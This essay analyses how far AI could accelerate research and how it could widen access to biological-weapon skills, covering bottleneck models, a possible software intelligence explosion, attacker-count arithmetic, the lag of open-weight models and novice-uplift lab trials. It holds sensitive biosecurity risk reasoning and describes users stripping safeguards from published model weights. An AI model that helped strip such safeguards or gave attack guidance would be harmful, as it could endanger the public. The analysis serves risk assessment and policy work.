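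Jones calls AI "transformative" if it speeds up progress tenfold, which is roughly how much economic growth sped up with the industrial revolution. If θ is −1, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks to reach that speedup, even if it were infinitely good at them. If it took over 80% of the tasks, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive. Amodei has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By these numbers, such a country would fall short of a tenfold speedup if most research tasks could not be done on a computer.

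Jones sees a second bottleneck for the economy as a whole. Living standards depend on many industries, so the slow ones hold back the average even when others advance quickly. This limit does not apply to dangerous technology, since a single fast-moving field could produce a ruinous invention while the rest of science stood still. It may affect protection more. A defence against a new disease, for example, might need advances in detection, treatment and manufacturing, and the slowest of the three would determine how soon it was ready.

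The model's multiples describe only the initial jump in the rate of progress. If new ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which Jones thinks likely for economic growth and for computer chips, later gains will be smaller. He also holds wages and equipment prices fixed, although AI that changed the whole economy would change both. Finally, he assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a new instrument can remove some tasks and create others.

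Jones models research in general. He mentions national security as one possible goal of research, but he does not estimate his three quantities for weapons. For inventions in general, a lasting speed-up by a factor of 1.44 would bring a century's worth in 69 years, while a factor of 225 would bring them in little more than five months. Institutions might adapt to the first speed-up, but they would have no time to adapt to the second.

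### How strong the bottlenecks are

The best evidence on θ comes from a study that Jones published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it to be below zero in every one, with a median of about −1. But they worked from differences among the people doing the research, so their estimates measure only how people's contributions combine. The model depends on whether a brilliant machine can make up for a slow laboratory, which the study did not test.

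The figures in the table depend heavily on θ, which sets how strong the bottlenecks are. With weaker bottlenecks, at θ = −1/2, infinitely good machines would multiply progress by 3.4 with no further automation, by 27 if AI took over half of human tasks, and by 3,375 if it took over 90%. With the strongest possible bottlenecks, where the slowest task sets the pace, these multipliers would fall to 1.5, 3 and 15. Even then, each further tenth of automation would add more than the one before.

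Jones also points out that inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists' understanding has not improved at anything like that rate. The San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave that April, argues that bottlenecks prevent infinite gains and gives a broader comparison. Over about fifty years, the number of calculations a dollar can buy grew by a factor of roughly 10^17, while productivity in the whole economy roughly tripled.

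The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computers. If ideas have been getting harder to find, research would have slowed without better tools, so computing may have contributed a lot even though progress was steady. Jones concedes that nobody has a good measure of progress in economics. His examples make it very unlikely that θ is close to 1, but they don't show whether it is closer to −1/2 or −2, which makes an enormous difference for a largely automated field.

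### Mathematics and drug development

Jones suggested in 2025 that a superintelligence could greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is mental, but might speed up drug development only modestly. An early test of the mathematics prediction came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

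Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes two of the famous results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One was a proof that L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The other settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for years. She said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October. By the next day, the proof had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, while human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

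These proofs fit Jones's bottom row well. Once somebody has stated a conjecture precisely, what remains is finding a proof, writing it out and checking it, and a computer can do all three without waiting for an experiment to finish. The proofs don't provide a speed-up factor, though, because nobody knows how long mathematicians would have needed for the same problems.

Even here, the model solved or advanced only about 9% of the problems it received, and the mathematics itself was the obstacle on most of the others. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check. People had to examine the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. Human checking is an obvious candidate for the next bottleneck when AI can write hundreds of papers at once.

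The Unique Games result is an example of what Amodei calls intrinsic complexity. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. A cleverer programmer would probably gain very little on the hardest cases of such problems.

Drug development is close to the opposite extreme. Researchers have to identify what goes wrong in a disease, work out the structure and behaviour of the proteins involved, find a compound that interferes with them, and test it in cells, animals and finally people. AlphaFold helps with part of the second step. Amodei notes that experiments on animals can take months and those on people often take years. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of experiments that nobody can shorten. Even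 if everything else became instantaneous, the project would still take six years, making it less than twice as fast.

Amodei disputes the assumption that the experiments would stay the same. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that chooses which experiments to run, directs people or robots to carry them out, and invents better methods. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make them ten times as often. His best example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system it comes from since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

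Better thinking might have shortened the delay in developing CRISPR. But Amodei picked his cases from the successes, and hindsight makes a successful idea look more obvious than it was. An estimate of the returns to intelligence in biology would also have to count the promising ideas that failed when tested. If most ideas fail, researchers would still need experiments to find the few that work, and having ten times as many ideas would mainly leave more of them waiting to be tested.

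A weapons programme would face different bottlenecks from a drug company. It would not need years of trials to show that a product is safe for patients, but it would have to work in secret and could not draw on thousands of outside laboratories to find its mistakes. Neither the results from mathematics nor the slow pace of medicine therefore necessarily applies to weapons.

### Software that improves itself

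AI research lies between these two fields. Most of the work takes place on computers, but the experiments need enormous amounts of computing power. By December 2026, AI wrote most of the leading laboratories' code and did a growing share of their research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI did all of that research. The paper comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean faster and faster progress from better software alone, with the amount of hardware fixed.

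Forethought estimates that, with human researchers, AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, meaning the same performance takes half the computing power. Training a leading system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that could train a fully capable AI researcher could soon run the equivalent of millions of them. Forethought guesses that efficiency might then double every month or two.

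Better software provides more research labour, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress would keep accelerating only if the first effect outweighed the second. In one of Forethought's examples, a single AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so a second AI can run on the same hardware. If the next two doublings require 6 and then 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes 1.5 months and the third just over one. If that pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would intervene first.

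Forethought uses a number, *r*, for how many times software capability doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Historical data on image recognition suggest a value of about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for four other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After roughly adjusting for improvements that these figures don't include, Forethought estimates that *r* is between 1 and 4.

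The main objection is that improving hardware may explain much of the past progress, since researchers made all those gains while computing power was growing rapidly. Each new scale of computing let them make easy discoveries, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales. If experiments and ideas combine with a negative θ, as tasks do in Jones's model, millions of extra researchers would mostly be waiting to use the same chips.

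Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If a training run takes half the computing power it used to, researchers can do twice as many on the same machines. They can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might catch mistakes before a run begins, stop unpromising runs early, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

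These workarounds are plausible, but they work only if small experiments remain informative. If a discovery matters only when it holds in the largest systems, researchers must test it there, and small runs won't help much. Forethought accepts that fixed hardware would slow progress and lowers its estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2.

The two ends of that range lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so software improves eightfold in seven months and the next doubling takes eight more. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the level of software in the model becomes infinite in less than four months. The estimate supports treating an explosion as a serious possibility, but not as the expected result.

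There is little direct evidence on whether ideas can replace computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that, if the two are complements, an acceleration could last only until computing power became the bottleneck. Epoch knew of no good estimate of how strongly they depend on each other. A separate study, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treats an explosion as possible only if research labour can readily replace computing power. Its two ways of modelling the question gave diverging results.

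Training time is another obstacle, since the most capable systems can take months to train. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to speed up training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful system. If each run were shorter than the last, training would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Training data might also run short, because AI developers have relied on its exponential growth. Forethought replies that software progress includes learning to get the same abilities from less data.

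*Against the singularity hypothesis* separates such claims into three parts: some quantity has to grow, its growth has to accelerate, and the acceleration has to cause a break in human history. Forethought's calculations cover the first two parts for AI capability. The third also depends on what the resulting systems could do outside a data centre. A software explosion would make machines far more productive within months and would probably automate most research that people do at a desk. It would not make cells grow faster or build a particle accelerator, so at first its effect on physical technology would depend on how much of the research behind that technology still had to happen in a laboratory.

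## How lower skill requirements change the number of possible attackers

Slow experiments and scarce computing power hold back invention, but they are less of an obstacle to someone who only wants to copy what specialists can already do. According to the argument about wider access, AI could supply the skill such a person lacks.

### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei made the argument at length in January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from Bill Joy's essay and reasons roughly as follows:

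1. Killing people on a vast scale takes both ability and motive.
2. Few people have the ability today, and they may be less likely than others to have the motive.
3. AI could give the ability to people who already have the motive.
4. There may be many such people, so sooner or later one of them would act.

Few people dispute that a deliberate attack requires both ability and motive. Amodei is discussing individuals and small groups here, and treats governments separately. He worries more about large organisations when the danger is a seizure of power, because seizing power requires overcoming everyone else. When attacking is much easier than defending, even weak attackers can do great damage, so he worries about the most numerous attackers.

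To explain why ability and motive may be negatively correlated, Amodei describes the sort of person who could release a plague today. This person probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. He admits there are exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. He thinks such cases become famous because they are so unusual.

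He also acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated. He answers that the people who succeed at a very difficult attack will be very able, even if able people seldom want to attack anyone. That would explain why educated people carry out difficult attacks, but not why they would carry out attacks that take little skill.

Amodei worries more about a chatbot patiently helping someone over weeks or months than about the facts it can recite. He compares this help to technical support for someone who doesn't understand computers. It might supply some of the expert judgement that novices lack. A disturbed loner could then have the abilities of a trained virologist without the career and temperament that usually go with them.

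### A bell curve of skill

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point years earlier with his half-joking "Moore's Law for Mad Science". In the version quoted by *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The number of people who meet that requirement can grow much faster than the requirement falls.

Suppose that skill at some project follows a bell curve, and that at first only people at least four standard deviations above average can complete it. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one of the average.) Suppose also that each improvement in AI lowers the requirement by one standard deviation.

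| Skill required, in standard deviations above average | Able people per billion | Increase over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32,000 | |
| 3 | 1.35 million | 43 times |
| 2 | 23 million | 17 times |
| 1 | 159 million | 7 times |
| 0 | 500 million | 3 times |

A step in assistance multiplies the number of possible attackers most when the project is hardest, and each further step of the same size multiplies it by less. The number of people added grows at first, from about 1.3 million per billion in the first step to 341 million per billion in the last one shown. Once the skill requirement falls below average, each further step adds fewer people than the one before.

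As AI assistance increases, the number of people able to carry out a project grows at an accelerating rate at first and saturates later. The scaling assumption therefore holds on this route while the project remains far beyond ordinary people. If AI had already made the project easy enough for someone of average skill, half of people could already do it, so further help could at most double that number.

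Yudkowsky's law implies slower growth in the number of possible attackers than it seems to. A standard deviation in IQ is 15 points, so at one point every 18 months, the requirement would take 22.5 years to fall by one standard deviation. The number of people who meet the requirement would grow by about 18% a year on average as it fell from four standard deviations above the mean to three, and by about 13% a year as it fell from three to two.

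Nobody has shown that the relevant skills follow a bell curve. Laboratory skill comes largely from training, so the real distribution probably has clumps, with a few people who hold the right doctorate and many more who have some other science degree. Amodei believes that AI systems without safeguards may soon be useful enough to guide someone from the larger group through the whole process of making a biological weapon. A drop in the required skill could add far more possible attackers than the bell curve suggests if it reached such a clump, but almost none if it fell between clumps.

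*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a model to estimate the risk of attack from an increase in the number of science and engineering graduates with a dangerous ability. The model draws on historical cases, experts' estimates and the frequency of comparable events.

The example also assumes that everyone above the cut-off succeeds and everyone below it fails. If AI instead tripled every person's chance of success, the number of successes would only triple. Lowering the requirement from four standard deviations to about 3.7 would have the same effect. Amodei reports that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, much less than the 43-fold increase in the table.

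### How rare the motive is

Most people with the skill to carry out an attack have no wish to kill anyone. Suppose that one person in a million has that wish, regardless of skill. Among a billion adults, the expected number with both the skill and the motive is then 0.03 if an attack requires skill four standard deviations above the mean, 1.35 if it requires three, and 23 if it requires two. The chance that at least one such person exists rises from 3% to 74% to near certainty.

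If only one person in a billion has the motive, the chance is still about 2% after both steps. The rarity of the motive doesn't affect the multipliers of 43 and 17, but it determines whether the result is large enough to matter. Amodei doesn't estimate how rare the motive is, and writes only that there are "potentially a large number" of such people.

A negative correlation between skill and motive would make the multipliers larger. If the motive were three times as common in each band of skill as in the band above, the two steps would multiply the number of people with both ability and motive by about 126 and 49. If it were a third as common, the multipliers would be about 15 and 6. The argument can therefore hold without a negative correlation, though the increase would be less steep.

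The share of people with the motive can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Amodei writes that serial killing was very common in the 1970s and 1980s, then declined over the next two decades as mass shootings became more common. He knows of no technological change behind the shift and thinks killers were copying one another. A similar shift could make an estimate based on past attacks much too low or much too high.

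### Whether people would go through with it

Amodei says the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely seen raised, is that people may not attempt the attacks that AI makes possible. The unskilled people who would gain most from AI are often disturbed and unpredictable. A biological attack might infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months of work even with an AI explaining each step, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

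The point about patience is especially strong because skilled people also tend to have the discipline to finish a long project. Suppose that half of the motivated people more than four standard deviations above the mean in skill would persist for months, but only one in twenty of those between three and four would. Lowering the requirement from four to three would then multiply the number of persistent attackers by about 5 instead of 43.

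Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". A loner's motives can change for any reason or none, and people have already used language models in attacks, though not biological ones. Some terrorists are patient and are not disturbed loners, and he cites the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who put great time and effort into their attack. He adds that even a very rare motive has to arise only once.

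He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he sees a serious risk of a major attack when the chances are added up across millions of people and a few years.

The reply shows that the lack of attempts so far is a poor guarantee against future ones, but it doesn't establish how likely an attempt is. A 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 1% over a decade, while a 10% chance each year adds up to about 65%. An attempt would come "sooner or later" in both cases, but governments would have far more time to respond in the first. AI could also weaken the objection about patience by doing more of the work. Nobody has measured how many violent people would persist with such help, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could.

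### Materials and detection

If a project depends on something scarce, few additional people may be able to complete it even if many more have the skill. For example, a 43-fold increase in the number of people who could design a nuclear weapon would barely change the number who could build one.

Amodei thinks biology offers less protection of this kind, because advances in the field have made materials much easier to get. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order filled a test order that should have alarmed them. He supports legally requiring such companies to screen orders. Screening would work against attackers whether or not they used AI, but he thinks it should supplement safeguards on AI systems rather than replace them.

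Detection might become easier or harder as more people attempt attacks. Amodei writes that skilled attackers tend to be hard to catch, which suggests that less skilled ones would make more mistakes. But investigators can follow only so many leads. If they can handle 100 plots a year, they may stop nearly all of 50 but could miss most of 500.

AI companies can also catch people who ask for help. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has used a classifier, a separate program that checks its models' answers and blocks those related to biological weapons. This has added nearly 5% to the cost of running some models. Some other companies have classifiers, but Amodei fears that companies will be tempted to remove them to stay competitive.

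The fractions of people who get past each of these obstacles multiply. Suppose one motivated person in ten would persist, one in ten of those could get the materials, and half of those who did would escape detection. Only one motivated person in 200 would then get past all three obstacles. In a population of a billion where one person in a million has the motive, the chance that at least one person could carry out an attack would be about 0.02% if it required skill four standard deviations above the average, 0.7% at three, 11% at two and 55% at one.

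In this example, the obstacles keep the risk low for longer, but they don't stop it from rising steeply. To offset the first step, defenders would have to cut the share of people who get past the obstacles by a factor of 43. They might manage that by controlling an essential material, since one effective control would stop everyone who needs that material. Doing it through policing alone would be much harder.

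### How capability spreads

A company's classifiers and monitoring work only on models whose use it controls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why others eventually get models of the same quality. Money spent on training buys computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. In an extended version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write this as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the investment, *f*ₕ(*i*) is the number of operations it buys, and *p* is the resulting performance. Cheaper hardware improves *f*ₕ, and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ.

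The improvements make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance, so more people can afford to do it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The improvements also let developers get better performance from a given budget, so the biggest spenders advance too (the performance effect).

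Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. The company with the largest budget gets it first, then firms with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By then the leader is well ahead and may have discovered a more dangerous Capability Y.

If training costs fell at the image classifier's rate, by a factor of about 3.8 a year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $1 million a little over five years later. The rate for the largest language models may be quite different, and leading developers keep some improvements to themselves. Some dangerous abilities may also appear first in cheap, specialised models. Training AlphaFold, for instance, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

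The performance effect protects people only if the leaders can turn their advantage into a defence, because an attacker needs only a model good enough for the task. Pilz and colleagues suggest that advanced models might find weaknesses in software before attackers could exploit them with weaker models, but that even a very capable biology model might not find cures for harmful agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

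Some advocates of controls on AI go further and argue that as models get cheaper, so will expert advice and any weapon whose cost is mostly expertise. Free expertise would cut the cost of a $10 million project by 90% if experts accounted for $9 million of it, but by only 10% if they accounted for $1 million. The argument therefore applies much better to biological weapons, where expertise is a larger share of the cost, than to nuclear ones. Even for biological weapons, it assumes that AI can replace the experts' practical work as well as their advice.

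### The lag of open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify the model without having to train one. The safeguards on a leading closed model can therefore hold back a new ability for roughly as long as it takes for someone to release an open-weight model that matches that model.

In late 2026, open-weight models were three to four months behind closed ones in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on one index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January, or eight points on its index. Mozilla's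 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, with the leading closed models able to handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla advocates open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them in mid-2026, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, written for Epoch AI in October, gives a slightly higher figure, but it used different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap had started to widen again.

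Cost is not much of an obstacle either. AISI compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. It found that on tasks both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI systems within a year.

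Publishing a model's weights weakens several of the protections in the example. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and run the model on private systems that nobody monitors, and that the developer can't withdraw the model once it is published. Suppliers could still screen orders for materials, and police could still investigate suspects, but the AI company would no longer see requests for help.

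These lags don't tell us exactly when a particular danger will spread. AISI warns that its results apply only to computer security, and none of these comparisons measures how much models help with biological weapons. The figures also start from the release of a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case they had more warning than the figures show. Even so, a law requiring companies to screen orders for genetic material would probably take longer than four to seven months to pass and take effect.

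## What biology trials show about benchmark scores and real ability

Much of the evidence on how much AI helps with biology comes from written tests, and by early 2025 models were beating specialists on many of them. The best-known result is from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing laboratory work that has gone wrong. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

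The 94% is a ranking against experts, not the share of questions answered correctly. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts scored 22% on average. A model could therefore outscore nearly all of them and still get most of the questions wrong.

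Rising scores on such tests were unsurprising. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of AI safety benchmarks, found that models with more general ability also tended to have more hazardous knowledge. The study did not show that anyone could use that knowledge.

Some older tests have become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in the hard tasks thought to matter most for real risks. An average over all the questions would therefore understate recent progress.

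Newer tests are closer to laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real projects up to the moment when the researchers had to choose their next experiment. It covered 20 such decisions, each with 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert might give such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice would not know which hint to give.

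OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, points to another weakness of older tests. They rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday lab work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations.

Even a realistic written test doesn't require anyone to do lab work. Epoch AI has said that the biological tests AI companies use arguably miss important physical obstacles, and that answering the most sceptical critics will probably require trials in which people do the work by hand.

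### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

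Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three "core" tasks together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and supplied a fully equipped laboratory. They told participants what to achieve but not how. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

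The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

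| Task | Internet only | AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| First core task | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Extension | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The first core task came closest, with a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant (P = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may have kept attending when their work was going well. The researchers also made several comparisons, so they could easily have found one significant difference by luck.

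The AI group also succeeded at the first core task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that treated each person's progress through a task as a single outcome, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

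More than half of the internet group succeeded at the first core task, which the researchers expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that novices can pick up basic laboratory skills fairly easily. The second and third core tasks were much harder than expected.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, so chance could have reversed the result.

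The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference the trial could easily have detected. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, which made the trial much less sensitive. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

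The trial rules out a very large effect for these participants and models. If each of the 77 people in the AI group had a one-in-four chance of finishing, the probability that four or fewer would finish was about one in 200,000.

The completions were also concentrated among a few able people. Participants had to succeed at the first core task before they could attempt the third. If success at the second had been unrelated to success at the third, about 2% of the internet group (18% of 12%) and 3% of the AI group would have completed all three. The actual rates were higher in both groups, which suggests that people who managed one difficult task were more likely to manage the other. With so few of these people, random assignment may not have divided them evenly between the groups.

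Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3. These are probably the best estimates of uplift from the trial, although the researchers chose the analysis afterwards and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

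The trial did not test whether anyone could carry out a whole project, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous process. Some tasks were also simpler than their real equivalents. On the other hand, a determined person could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and could study between sessions, which participants were not allowed to do.

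### Other studies of novices

The result of a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States looks more favourable to AI. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a harmless three-day procedure. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

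With such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't measure what novices can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the trial as a pilot and don't claim statistical significance. They argue that people vary too much for small trials to measure the size of the effect, so studies like theirs should focus on how AI helps, for example by recording success at many points in a procedure.

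AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and working without it. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked either only with AI or only without it. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or to about three and a half times the original level. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

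On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, above the experts' 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because every participant had received the most useful scientific paper in advance. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on the other problems may have come from finding the right information.

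The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. Novices sometimes trusted their own judgement over the model's when they shouldn't have. Nearly 90% of novices gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be weakening one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results are good evidence about the expertise people can use at a desk but much weaker evidence about practical skill. Zhang and colleagues call AI's effect in physical laboratories an urgent open question.

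The computer study and the Active Site trial used models of roughly the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models probably don't explain why AI more than tripled accuracy in the first and had a small, uncertain effect in the second. The kind of work is a more likely explanation. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. After eight weeks, people with AI thought it less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

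Anthropic's own tests gave a result between these two. Dario Amodei reported that by mid-2025 AI might have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The intervals from Active Site's trial include a doubling but not a tripling. Amodei's estimate is hard to compare with the trial, because "several relevant areas" may not include the kind of practical work that Active Site tested. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's internal trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

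### What forecasters expected

Before the results of Active Site's trial were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

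The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work was to learn. But the virologists were a small group, and their forecasts did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

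This was a modest change considering how wrong most of the forecasts had been. Even the fifteen people who predicted the trial best only lowered their median estimate from 0.18% to 0.10%. But a small change was not necessarily a mistake, since a large outbreak could come from a laboratory accident or from trained people who need no help from a chatbot.

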